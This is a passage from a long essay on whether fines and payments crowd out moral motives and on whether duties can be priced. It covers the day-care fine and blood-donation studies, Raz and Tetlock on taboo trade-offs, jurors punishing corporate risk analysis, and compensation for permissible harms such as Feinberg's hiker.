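Ellingsen and Mohlin also asked people how socially appropriate it is to collect a child fifteen minutes late, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was −0.28 with no fine, −0.07 with a $1 fine and −0.06 with a $10 fine. People disapproved of lateness less when there was a fine, though on average they still thought it slightly wrong. If they disapproved less because the fine compensated someone, a $10 fine should have made lateness much more acceptable than a $1 fine did. The tiny difference suggests that any fine, whatever its size, partly cancels the obligation. Ellingsen and Mohlin conclude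 only that the ratings do not clearly favour their own explanation.

### Moral consumers

Fosgerau and Weibull (November 2026), in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*, show that a payment can change how moral people behave without changing their morals. Their model describes shoppers who decide what to buy partly by asking what would happen if some share of other people followed the same rule. That share is zero for a completely selfish shopper and rises to everyone for a shopper who strictly follows Kant's principle.

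Take a shopper who uses a share of one half. A product costs $10 to make and does $4 of environmental damage, which everyone bears equally. With no tax, she gives half the damage moral weight and buys the product only if it is worth more than $12 to her. Now suppose the government adds a $4 tax and returns the money to the public:

| | Price | Extra she requires for moral reasons | She buys if it is worth more than |
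|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $10 | $2 | $12 |
| $4 tax, and she doesn't know that the public gets the money back | $14 | $2 | $16 |
| $4 tax, and she knows that the public gets the money back | $14 | $0 | $14 |

In the last row, her purchase costs the public $4 in damage and she pays $4 in tax, so she has nothing left to feel bad about. Her morals have not changed, although someone who saw only her purchases might conclude that the tax had destroyed her conscience, because she used to hold back for moral reasons and no longer does. Fosgerau and Weibull make the same point and say that this change in behavior is not crowding out.

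The right tax therefore depends on what people know. If a product should be bought only by someone who values it at more than $14, which covers both its production and the damage, then a $4 tax is correct for shoppers who know about the refund. For those who don't, the government should charge $2, because their consciences deter them as much as another $2 of tax would. Fosgerau and Weibull cite surveys in Canada and Switzerland in which many people did not know that they received refunds from a carbon tax.

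Fosgerau and Weibull say that the model does not explain the day-care experiment. Although the payment removes the shopper's moral reason to hold back, the price still goes up by more than the moral cost goes down. A 10-shekel fine would make lateness less attractive by 10 shekels to a parent who doesn't know that the money comes back to parents, and by 5 to a parent who does know and uses a share of one half. Neither parent should be late more often. Past fines also don't affect behaviour in the model, so it can't explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended. And in Haifa the money went to the centre, not back to parents.

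### Paying people to do good

Researchers have tested payments for doing good more often than fines for doing wrong. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee carried out the best-known study in 1993, in a part of Switzerland where the government was considering a site for nuclear waste. Just over half of the residents they surveyed said they would accept the waste in their community. They then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident a yearly sum, with offers from about $2,000 to $6,500. Only about a quarter said yes, and raising the offer persuaded hardly anyone.

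Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought that many residents had been willing to accept the waste out of civic duty and that the offer of money weakened that willingness. The offer might also have suggested to residents that the waste was more dangerous than they had thought, but few respondents said they saw a connection between the amount of money and the risk. Still, agreeing in an interview did not commit anyone to living with the waste, so respondents could easily sound public-spirited.

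Newer research on the same subject suggests the opposite. In a randomised choice experiment by Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, people were less willing to accept nuclear power when a waste site might be built nearby. The researchers interpreted this as free riding, meaning that people wanted the electricity but not their share of the burden, and found that economic incentives reduced it. The experiment isn't quite a replication of the earlier work, because it did not offer compensation to people who had already agreed to take the waste without payment.

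In 1970 the sociologist Richard Titmuss suggested that paying blood donors might reduce the supply of blood. When Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson tested this in Sweden, fewer women were willing to become donors when they were offered money, but payment had no clear effect on men. The effect on women disappeared when people could give the payment to charity, which suggests that some women wanted to show themselves or others that they were not donating for the money. In later field trials, rewards such as gift cards mostly attracted more donors.

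*Incentives for prosocial activities*, a research review from IZA World of Labor, reports that early studies often found that payment crowded out people's own motives, but that in many cases incentives have since led to more good deeds at a reasonable cost. A greater concern in the review is that paying for one good deed may draw people away from others.

In some experiments, small payments still do worse than none. *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024) describes an experiment in which students collected donations for charity. Students on low pay collected less than those with no reward, and students given a non-monetary reward collected the most. The researchers had told the students that their pay did not come out of the charities' funds, so they were not holding back to save the charities money.

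*Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) shows how hard it is to tell a weaker sense of duty from a change in what people believe. Its experiment involved 513 adults who were hesitant about vaccines. One in seven was willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine without payment but refused it when asked to consider a payment. Thinking about the payment also lowered the share who considered the vaccine safe by nine percentage points and reduced prosocial attitudes towards vaccination by ten points. So the payment seems to have made people both more suspicious of the vaccine and less inclined to have it for other people's sake, two effects that Gneezy and Rustichini could not separate.

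People may also respond to a reward in a purely calculating way. *Playing 'Hard to Get'* (2014) explains how someone who would happily do a job for nothing may refuse once rewards become possible, hoping for a bigger one later. A blood donor who hears that the clinic may start paying next month has a good reason to wait, and his sense of duty might be as strong as before.

### After the payment stops

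If people still behave worse after a payment is withdrawn, that is the best sign that it has done lasting damage to their sense of duty. While the payment is available, they may behave differently just because the terms are different, but that can't explain worse behavior that continues after it ends.

The largest body of evidence on this comes from conservation schemes that pay farmers, fishers and other resource users to protect the environment. Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025), in *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, combined experiments in which 2,894 real-life resource users made 44,540 decisions. On average, payments increased conservation, and after they stopped, people did not conserve less than they would have without them. Payments worked better when recipients also benefited from the conservation, but there was no sign that this affected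 conservation after the payments stopped.

These were games played for money in the field, and Vorlaufer and his colleagues have doubts about how well they predict what people do with their own land. Even so, their finding is much broader than the day-care study's. It is hard to believe that payments reliably weaken people's sense of duty when thousands of decisions by people who depend on forests and fisheries show no such effect on average.

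*Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* reports eight laboratory experiments in which one player acted as an employer and offered a wage, and another decided how hard to work. Workers in such games usually work harder for a generous employer even when nobody can make them. Incentive contracts reduced this voluntary effort even after the incentives ended, including among players who dealt with each other repeatedly.

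That was mostly because employers offered lower wages, not because workers' sense of obligation wore away. Workers still returned generosity at about the same rate, but they received less of it. Anyone who measured only the workers' effort would have wrongly blamed the workers. The same could be true at a day-care centre if the teachers became less friendly once the manager started fining parents, though nobody recorded whether this happened.

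### Markets and mice

Some writers make the broader claim that buying and selling makes people less moral. The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this claim in 2013. Their participants could receive money if they agreed to the killing of a mouse that would otherwise live. Those who bargained with other participants over the mouse's life were more willing to let it die than those who decided alone.

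But the bargainers had faced the decision many times, while the people who decided alone had faced it only once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagmur Özdemir later repeated the experiment and had people decide alone repeatedly too. They found that repetition, not trading, accounted for the decline in moral behaviour. So the experiment mostly showed what happens when people face the same moral choice again and again. The same thing would happen to a father who was tempted to be late every afternoon, with or without a fine.

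In a 2023 study, Christoph Huber and colleagues tested whether competition makes people behave less morally. They invited research teams to design experiments and ran 45 of the designs. On average, competition made people behave slightly worse, but the results varied a good deal from one design to another. A single experiment in this field, even a careful one, therefore can't be expected to give the general answer.

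### When payments backfire, and by how much

The experiments don't support a general rule that pricing a duty weakens it. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011), a survey of 50 experiments, found that incentives often interfere with moral motives but sometimes strengthen them. It identifies four ways in which an incentive can change people's motives. People can learn something from it about whoever introduced it, as parents may have inferred from the fine that the manager was lenient. They can also take it as a sign of what behaviour is appropriate, or feel controlled by it, and it can affect which preferences they acquire over time.

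Only the last of these would give much support to the claim that pricing permanently erodes a duty. The main evidence for that claim comes from the day-care studies, in which lateness stayed high for weeks after the fine ended, but the information explanation accounts for this result just as well.

Payments seem most likely to backfire when they are small and when people were already acting for moral reasons. In Kornhauser's experiment, payments backfired only among people who cared about others, and only when the partner received the money. Payments and fines are probably also more likely to backfire when nobody has spelled out the rules beforehand, since people then read more into a new fine. A large fine in a clear contract, where nobody expects a favour, should work much as economists predict.

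The effect on particular people can differ from the average effect. In Haifa, lateness doubled after the fine, one of the largest effects found. In the conservation experiments, the average effect after payments ended was about zero. The average was also zero in Kornhauser's experiment, but only because the payment led some people to behave better and others worse. A fine could therefore increase lateness at a centre where nearly all the parents are conscientious, even if it would reduce lateness at a centre full of selfish parents.

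Existing studies don't show how much the size of a payment matters. Steward, Macis and colleagues point out that the field studies took place in such different settings that it is hard to isolate and compare the effects of different amounts. One remedy is to vary many conditions within a single experiment. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) describes an experiment in which 7,100 people played games where each player could contribute to a shared fund. To find out when punishment helps, the researchers randomly assigned groups to games with different rules. Nobody has yet done the same for fines that might lead people to treat a duty as something they can pay to avoid.

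### How to tell a changed norm from new information

Both of Gneezy and Rustichini's explanations predict that lateness will rise when a centre with a vague contract introduces a fine. An experiment that could tell them apart would also need centres where parents already know what will happen if they are late. Some centres could promise in writing, before any fine, that no child will ever lose a place because a parent came late. The explanations then make different predictions:

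| What parents know | Is there a fine? | Lateness if the fine works as information | Lateness if the fine turns a favour into a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing definite | No | Low | Low |
| Nothing definite | Yes | High | High |
| No child will lose a place | No | High | Low |
| No child will lose a place | Yes | Somewhat lower, because being late now costs money | High |

The Haifa experiment covered only the first two rows, where the predictions are the same. In the third row, parents who had been afraid of losing their place would start to come late even without a fine, while parents who were being considerate to the teacher would carry on as before. Parents could take the promise that "no child will lose a place" to mean that the centre doesn't mind lateness, so the notice would also have to say that a teacher has to stay behind whenever a parent is late.

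The experiment could also test Ellingsen and Mohlin's explanation if some centres gave the fine to the teacher and told parents so. If they are right, conscientious parents at these centres should be late more often than those whose fines go to the owner. The researchers should also ask parents, before and after, how wrong they think it is to be late and how they think the manager would respond. Otherwise they will again have to guess parents' motives from their behaviour.

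Ten centres would be far too few, because each of the four groups would have only two or three, and centres differ a lot even without a fine. At the start of the Haifa study, one centre had fewer than five late arrivals a week and two had more than thirteen. Someone other than the researchers should also check the counts.

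## Can duties and money be measured on one scale?

Two things are commensurable if someone can compare them on a single scale of value. A father who decides that half an hour at his desk is worth a 10-shekel fine is treating a promise and a sum of money as commensurable. Economists assume that nearly everything is commensurable. Some philosophers disagree, and think that such a father has misunderstood his promise.

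Some ways of denying that duties and money can be measured on one scale are much harder to believe than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two versions from the philosopher James Griffin. In the stronger, "trumping", any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. If safety trumped money, no risk would be too small to spend on, just as if death had infinite weight. In the weaker, "discontinuity", enough of one value outranks any amount of another. Keating's view of the injured technician resembles discontinuity. He thinks terrible suffering outranks any number of disappointed viewers, but he needn't say the same about a bruise.

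In both of Griffin's versions, people can still say which of two things is better. Joseph Raz claimed that sometimes neither is better and the two aren't equally good either.

### Refusing to price a friendship

Raz had argued that a promise excludes some reasons from consideration. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he made a related argument about friendship and marriage. Many people would be indignant if offered money to spend a month away from their spouse, but will take a month's work in another city partly for the pay. Suppose the sum is $8,000 in both cases and the couple would miss each other just as much. An economist would see these as the same trade. Raz thought they differ in meaning, because taking a job is an ordinary part of married life and selling time with one's spouse is not.

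Raz concluded that refusing to exchange a friendship for money is part of having one. A man who would drop his friend for $50,000 but not for $40,000 was never fully a friend, and the same would be true if his price were $5 million. Raz meant only that such a man misses out on friendship, not that friendship is worth more than money or that having a price is irrational. *Taboo Trade-offs*, by Fiske and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes a reaction that fits this argument. People asked to put a figure on their children or their loyalty to their country find the question offensive, not just hard.

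The argument applies to some duties better than others. A judge who works out what a verdict would be worth to her is already a bad judge, even if she then turns the bribe down. But the day-care teacher might happily sell half an hour of her time, and nobody would think less of her for naming a price.

The philosopher Ruth Chang imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, she separates the question of whether a friend must refuse from the question of whether the friendship and the money are comparable. This is a good objection to Raz, who treats friends' refusal as evidence that the two are not comparable. A friend might refuse at once because she has compared them and the friendship is obviously better, so the refusal fits both accounts.

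In *Incommensurability and moral value*, Mark Reiff argues that both sides are mistaken and that people are free to believe in incommensurability or not, depending on the kind of morality they want to live by. If he is right, nobody can settle the dispute by examining friendship and money more closely. People would have to ask which way of living is better, and Raz's remarks about what friends are like would be a reason to choose Raz's.

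### When a small improvement changes nothing

Raz also offered a test for incommensurability that doesn't depend on anyone being offended. Suppose a woman could become a lawyer on $90,000 a year or a clarinettist in an orchestra. She has thought hard about both and finds neither career better. Then the law firm raises its offer to $91,000. The steps of the argument are short:

- The law job at $91,000 is better than the law job at $90,000.
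- If the law job at $90,000 and the orchestra were equally good, the law job at $91,000 would be better than the orchestra.
- But she still doesn't think the law job is better than the orchestra.
- So the original options were not equally good, although neither was better than the other.

An economist can reply that she is just unsure. If her estimate of how much she would enjoy the law could be wrong by $20,000 a year, another $1,000 won't help her decide. That explanation is hard to rule out, though some people seem to know everything relevant about two lives and still can't rank them. A raise of $500,000 would probably persuade her, so even if the test works, it shows that the scale is very coarse, not that there is none.

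Her attitude may also cost her money. Suppose she accepts the law job at $91,000, swaps it for the orchestra because the orchestra is no worse, and then swaps the orchestra for the law job at $90,000 because that is no worse. She ends up in the same job for $1,000 a year less. She can avoid this by remembering what she has already turned down, but then her choice depends on her past as well as her current options.

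The test is less useful for duties than for careers. Someone who thinks the father must keep his promise instead of earning $40 in overtime would think the same if the overtime paid $41, so the small improvement changes nothing here either. But she thinks the promise takes priority, so she isn't torn between options she can't rank. When a little more money doesn't change someone's judgment, she may therefore be facing a hard choice or following a firm rule.

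### What people reveal when they take risks

Economists usually answer this question by looking at what people do. Kip Viscusi points out in *Corporate risk analysis* that people drive, fly and eat risky food, and that millions of them pay extra for airbags while few buy a car built like a tank. These choices put an implicit price on life, even though the same people refuse to name one.

Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, repeats an example from the American judge Stephen Breyer, who asked whether a regulation should cost $100 billion to save ten lives a year for forty years, or $250 million a life. Breyer calculated that this is like every buyer paying an extra $48,077 for a car that reduces the risk of death by 5 per cent, which hardly anyone would do.

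This is a convincing reply to anyone who says that safety trumps money, but it doesn't show that the trade-offs people make are justified. A judge who takes $50,000 to acquit a guilty man has revealed her price for a verdict, but nobody concludes that verdicts are worth $50,000. A driver who goes without a safety feature mostly accepts a risk to himself, whereas a company that leaves it out decides for other people. Viscusi argues that the company should provide the safety its customers would choose if they fully understood the risks. Even then, the price depends partly on what customers ought to know.

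A revealed price may also apply only to the terms on which someone accepted it. An economist who sees a man willingly take $8,000 for a month's work away from his wife might predict that he would also accept $8,000 just to stay away from her. Raz's example suggests that he would refuse.

*The Price of Our Values* (2025), by the French economists Augustin Landier and David Thesmar, examines how people balance their morals against economic costs. Suppose a shopper will pay $2 more for a shirt made without child labour but not $40 more. Her choice shows that she needs some way of deciding how much to give up, but not that she never cared about the children or that employing them is fine if it saves her $40. In his review for *Science*, George DeMartino said the book rose to a challenge that Amartya Sen had set his fellow economists, and showed how moral pluralism, the view that there are several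 basic values, undermines many of the assumptions of economics. A pluralist can accept that values have costs without accepting that they can all be ranked by a single sum.

### A hospital administrator and a sick child

If Raz is right, people should object to someone who considers a forbidden trade, even if he then refuses it. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) tested this with 228 people. Each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who runs a hospital.

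In half of the versions, Robert could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save five-year-old Johnny, or spend the money on better equipment and salaries to attract talented doctors. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it sets something sacred against something ordinary. In the other versions, Robert had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Tetlock calls this a tragic trade-off, because both sides are sacred. Robert either found the choice easy and decided quickly, or found it very difficult and decided after long thought. Participants then rated him, and the researchers combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

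| What Robert weighed | What he chose | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he decided slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life against $1 million | Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny's life against $1 million | The hospital's other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny's life against another boy's | Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Johnny's life against another boy's | The other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

In both cells of the top row, Robert saved Johnny rather than the money, but people were more than twice as outraged when he took a long time to decide. When he chose between the two boys, they were less outraged if he took his time. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that long deliberation shows respect when the choice is between lives, but makes the offence worse when it is between a life and money.

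People may not have been objecting to comparing a life with money. The Robert who decided slowly also found the decision difficult, so the experiment can't separate reactions to the time he took from reactions to his doubts. Someone who values a life at $14.2 million, as the Department of Transportation does, should also be alarmed by a manager who struggles to decide whether saving a child is worth $1 million. Spending the money on better equipment and doctors would save patients too. If the story had named those patients, Robert's choice would have looked much more like the one between the two boys.

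People also differ in what they consider taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student political activists about ordinary purchases, such as food and legal services, and about buying votes, adoption rights or a substitute for military service. The average outrage was 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the others. Conservatives, liberals and socialists were outraged by the second group of purchases, but libertarians were hardly annoyed, and socialists objected even to some of the ordinary purchases. There were only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists, but the differences between these two groups were large. Because such reactions vary with people's politics, they are weak evidence that some things have no price.

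### Offers of money in a real conflict

None of these students had anything at stake. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people who did: 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises the researchers described. Some, whom Ginges and colleagues call moral absolutists, said that no benefit to their people could ever justify giving way. They included 46 per cent of the settlers on giving up land and over 80 per cent of the refugees on the right to return to their former homes in Israel.

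The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a peace deal. In one experiment, the settlers read these versions:

- Israel gives up 99 per cent of the West Bank, takes in no refugees, and lives beside a Palestinian state.
- The same deal, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- The same deal, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

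People who were not absolutists were less hostile when the deal included an extra benefit, as an economist would expect. Absolutists were angrier about the improved deal and more supportive of violence against it. The pattern was the same in all three groups. Absolutists were also angrier in versions where the extra benefit was a life free from war or terrorism, so they were not just insulted by the offer of cash.

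The third version, in which the other side made a sacrifice, had the opposite effect. It gave the settlers no new practical benefit, since the basic deal already kept the refugees out. Yet the odds that an absolutist settler would strongly support violence were about a quarter of those under the basic deal. When the deal included a similar concession by Israel, the odds that an absolutist refugee would feel joy at a suicide attack roughly halved.

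The deals were hypothetical, and people may be more uncompromising in a survey than when considering a real treaty. But this is the best evidence that refusing to trade isn't always a way of asking for a higher price. It also counts against the idea that sacred values are infinite, because the absolutists minded giving up what they had said they never would less if the other side lost something sacred too. This is closer to Fiske's equality matching, in which people return like for like, than to a sale.

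Ordinary benefits matter too. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* reports a survey of representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians on 256 possible deals. Both groups, taken as a whole, preferred 55 of them to the status quo. The most popular deals included freedom of movement, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as a nation state for the Jewish people, a concession much like one that Ginges and colleagues had used as a taboo. The two results are compatible because a deal can appeal to most people on both sides while a minority would fight to stop it, and money may win over the majority but provoke that minority.

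### Jurors who punish the calculation

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people suffered burns in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The company had calculated that preventing such fires was worth about $2.40 a car, while moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59. One juror said afterwards, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." Viscusi thinks the company's real mistake was to value a life at about $200,000, a figure based on court awards. Using the $7 million that economists had adopted by the time of the trial, he puts the benefit at $77 a car, so a proper analysis would have shown that the tank was worth moving.

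In two studies, he tested whether jurors would accept an analysis that used a better number. Almost 700 people eligible for jury service read about a company that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million on a different electrical system but had not done so. The families had already received $800,000 each in compensation. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its decision.

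| How the company decided | Share who wanted punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| It did no analysis and thought the risk was small | 85% | $1 million |
| It valued each life at $800,000, like the courts | About the same | $3.5 million |
| It valued each life at $3 million, like the government's road safety agency | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer did an analysis, but the company never used it | 89% | $3 million |
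| Its analysis came with an explanation of how similar studies had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

The company that put the highest value on life received the heaviest punishment. Viscusi suggests that jurors used its $3 million as a starting point and went above it to send a message. If so, the higher award is partly an anchoring effect and is little evidence about sacred values. Explaining the purpose of the analysis helped, but three-quarters of the jurors still wanted to punish the company. In a related paper, Viscusi (2001) found that state judges were less likely than jurors to insist on zero risk.

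The jurors had a better case than Viscusi allows when he treats their reaction as a mistake. The new system cost $4 million for each life saved, so it failed a test that valued a life at $3 million. At today's figure of $14.2 million, it would pass easily. Jurors who thought the company should have spent the money were closer to current policy than the company was. The law also usually punishes people more for harm they foresaw. A juror can think lives have a price and still be harsher on a company that expected ten deaths than on one that hadn't assessed the risk.

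But if courts punish firms for analysing the safety of their products, firms will stop doing it. Viscusi believes this happened at General Motors. In 2014 the company recalled millions of cars, some of them with a faulty ignition switch that had caused at least thirteen deaths, and its 315-page report on the switch mentioned no safety study of the part. Company officials had told staff to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi would let companies use a sound analysis in their defence and stop plaintiffs from introducing it against them. This would remove one reason for firms to avoid such analysis, but it would also keep jurors from seeing the best evidence of what a company knew.

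### Asking the question another way

Psychologists say someone has a protected value if they think no benefit could justify harming a certain thing. Earlier studies had found that such people care less about numbers than others. Bartels and Medin suspected in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?* that this depended on the question people were asked.

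In one study, 74 students considered three dilemmas. One involved a dam that threatened 20 species of fish with extinction. Opening the dam would save them but wipe out some species downstream. Half of the students read that opening it would wipe out two species, said whether they would do it, and then gave the largest number of extinctions they would accept. The other half said yes or no to opening the dam if it would wipe out 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 species, answering separately for each number.

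Students with more protected values accepted smaller losses when they had to name a number (a correlation of −0.57) but larger losses when they went through the series (0.38). So the same kind of person looked like a strict rule-follower under one format and a utilitarian under the other. Bartels and Medin think that having to name a limit makes people ask whether they should kill any fish at all. A list, they think, implies that some trade is expected, so those who care most about fish try to save the most. They credit the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with a comparison to a family heirloom. Its owner may refuse to sell it at any price, but once she decides to sell, her respect for it makes her hold out for the best price.

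Each format had only 37 students, and the difference was not reliable for the famine dilemma, where nearly everyone had a protected value. Bartels and Medin also repeat a warning that a student who says yes to every number may just prefer to act, whatever the consequences. The study still shows that researchers can't infer from one refusal that a person ignores consequences.

### Value, signal or wording

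Some refusals are partly social signals. Observers in Tetlock's study trusted Robert more when he chose Johnny without hesitation, so people have a reason to refuse quickly when others are watching. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports that supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona showed less activity in brain regions linked to calculating costs when they said how far they would fight for sacred values than for other values. When they saw that their peers disagreed, one of those regions was more active in those who were more open to peer influence. But a signal can also be sincere. A friend who never considers the billionaire's offer reassures Eve because he really won't sell, and she would have no good reason to feel reassured if he were only pretending.

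Moral judgments also depend on how a choice is presented. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a trade they found outrageous once someone describes it as routine or tragic. Bartels, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, give the example of President Clinton's major donors, who were invited to spend a night in the Lincoln bedroom at the White House. The public was outraged, but less so when told that friends were doing favours for friends. This explanation worked best on Clinton's own supporters, who most wanted to believe it. Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, found that when people considered only a decision to do harm to prevent greater harm, their moral rules affected how they judged it. When they saw it next to the decision to let the greater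 harm happen, they went by the total harm.

Wording can't be the whole explanation, though. In the Israeli and Palestinian experiments, absolutists and other people read the same deals and reacted in opposite ways. The most plausible reading is that people have fairly stable commitments about which kinds of exchange are acceptable, and that wording affects which kind they think they are being offered. Such a commitment doesn't give a duty infinite weight. Bartels and colleagues describe a study in which a virus would kill billions of people unless someone killed one man. In that study, 68 per cent of participants said that killing him would break a moral rule, but only 24 per cent said that it would be wrong, all things considered. Many of them could weigh the duty against a catastrophe and still see it as a duty, which is different from being willing to sell it.

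## Does paying the victim make a harm permissible?

The father who was late because he stopped at a car crash may have been right to stop and still owe the teacher something. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the standard example of such a debt in 1978, and Loren Lomasky retells it in Chapman's collection *Compensatory Justice* (1991). A blizzard traps a hiker in the mountains. She finds a locked cabin, smashes a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thought she was right to do this but still infringed the owner's rights and owes him compensation.

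Feinberg borrowed a distinction from Judith Jarvis Thomson to reconcile these three views. A person infringes a right by bringing about what someone else had a right to prevent, and violates it only if she also acts wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's right without violating it.

Feinberg rejected the simpler view that property rights have an exception for emergencies, so that the hiker infringed nothing. On that view, he argued, she would owe the owner nothing, not even thanks. Similarly, if a dead man's debts use up his estate, his creditors owe his heir no compensation, because the heir's claim to the money was only provisional. Almost everyone thinks the hiker should pay for the chairs, so they must think the owner still had a right to them when she burned them.

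The Supreme Court of Minnesota reached the same result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the case Keating uses. It held that a shipowner had to pay for damage to a dock even though it was sensible to keep the ship tied there. The steamship Reynolds had just finished unloading at Duluth when the wind reached 50 miles an hour, and no tug would come out to it. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope as it wore through, while the waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The judges compared the shipowner to a starving man who may take food to stay alive but should pay for it when he can.

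The majority also said the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown her against the dock, or if the ropes had snapped through nobody's carelessness, because the damage would then have been bad luck. He had to pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship "at the expense of the dock". Justice Lewis dissented, arguing that a man who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners to use it accepts the risk of storms. This is a fair point about docks, whose owners can include storm damage in their charges, but it doesn't apply to the hiker, who had no agreement with the cabin's owner.

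### Why the innocent hiker should pay

The philosopher Philip Montague thought that the hiker owes nothing. A vandal who burned the same furniture would have to pay for it, and Montague found it implausible to put an innocent person in the same position. Their positions do differ, since the state may also punish the vandal, but that doesn't explain why the hiker should pay anything.

Lomasky reasons that because the chairs are gone, the loss must fall on the hiker, the owner or both, and neither is at fault. If only fault mattered, they should split it. But the hiker burned the chairs to save her own life, which she would consider well worth $300, and the owner gained nothing. Lomasky argues that people who can provide for their own needs should be the first to bear the cost of doing so, and that the hiker can see this as clearly as the owner can.

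He also changes the story to find out what justified the break-in:

- A thrill-seeker goes out only when he hears that a blizzard is coming. This is the forty-third cabin he has broken into, and he always pays generously. Lomasky thinks he wrongs the owner.
- A company has opened a shelter next to the cabin and charges ten times what the damage to the cabin would cost. The hiker can afford it. Lomasky thinks she has to use the shelter.
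- The company demands 80 per cent of everything the hiker owns and will ever earn. Lomasky thinks she may break into the cabin.

The judgement about the thrill-seeker is harsh, because it implies that he should have stayed outside and frozen. It seems more plausible that he did wrong by setting out. But the owner receives compensation in every version, while Lomasky's verdict changes with the hiker's need and her alternatives. So the payment can't be what makes the break-in permissible.

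### Nozick's question

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked why a society shouldn't let people do whatever they like to each other as long as they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if nothing had happened to her.

One of his answers was about who keeps the gains from a trade. Suppose the father at the day-care centre would gain $20 from another ten minutes at his desk, and the teacher would want at least $12 to stay with his child. If he has to ask her first, they might agree on $16, and each of them gains $4. If he may be late without asking and compensate her afterwards, he pays $12, which leaves her no better off than if he had come on time, and he keeps the whole $8. So if people could take things and pay compensation afterwards, they would always get the lowest price the other person would have accepted.

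A court could fix this by ordering the father to pay $16, or even $30. Lomasky thinks a wrong would remain. Suppose someone knows that you would gladly accept $10,000 to let him paint a moustache on your portrait of Immanuel Kant. It would still be wrong for him to put the money in your bank account and start painting. Lomasky argues that this is because people care about making their own decisions as well as about how things turn out. He says the same about a hiker who avoids the expensive shelter by breaking into the cabin and paying the owner three times the damage. The owner may be delighted and may forgive her, but he can forgive her only if she wronged him.

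Nozick's other answer was that people would dread having an arm broken even if they knew they would be fully compensated. Suppose attackers in a town of 1,000 people break ten arms a year and pay each victim $50,000. The ten victims may have nothing more to claim, but the other 990 have spent the year afraid and received nothing. No attacker could reasonably pay them, since no single attack caused their fear. Nozick concluded that a society has a reason to forbid such attacks outright, even if attackers would compensate their victims.

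Both answers are weak when it is impossible to ask first and the act isn't one that people dread. Nozick was more willing to let people act first and pay afterwards in such cases. The hiker could not reach the owner, and few people worry much that a freezing stranger will burn their chairs. Allowing this only in such cases seems right, but it means that compensation can replace asking only when asking is impractical.

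### A choice between performing and paying

Contracts are a harder test, because courts seem to accept payment in place of the duty itself. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes said that the duty to keep a contract means "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it", and nothing else. He recommended looking at the law as a bad man would, who doesn't care about right and wrong but wants to know what the courts will do to him. On this view, anyone who signs a contract can either do what it says or pay damages. But Holmes was describing legal duties, which he wanted people to stop confusing with moral ones.

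Economists later argued that it is often good for people to break a contract and pay damages, which they call efficient breach. The law professor and psychologist Tess Wilkinson-Ryan gives an example in *Demand for Breach* (2014). A seller agrees to sell a widget for $100, and the buyer's next best option would cost her $110. Before delivery, a second buyer offers the seller $111. If the seller breaks the contract, a court will make him pay the first buyer $10, leaving her as well off as if he had delivered.

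| | Seller delivers | Seller breaks the contract and pays $10 |
|---|---|---|
| What the seller ends up with | $100 | $111 − $10 = $101 |
| What a widget costs the first buyer | $100 | $110 − $10 = $100 |

The seller is a dollar better off and the first buyer has lost nothing. If the second buyer had offered only $109, the seller would have ended up with $99, so he would have delivered the widget to the first buyer. Because he must pay damages, he breaks the contract only when somebody else values the widget enough to cover the first buyer's loss.

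However, the widget could also reach the second buyer without a breach. The seller could deliver it to the first buyer, who could resell it for $111 and buy the substitute for $110. She, rather than the seller, would then be a dollar better off. When reselling is easy, the breach mainly decides who gets the extra dollar, which is Nozick's point about the gains from exchange. Efficient breach makes a real difference when reselling is difficult, for example because the first buyer doesn't know about the second.

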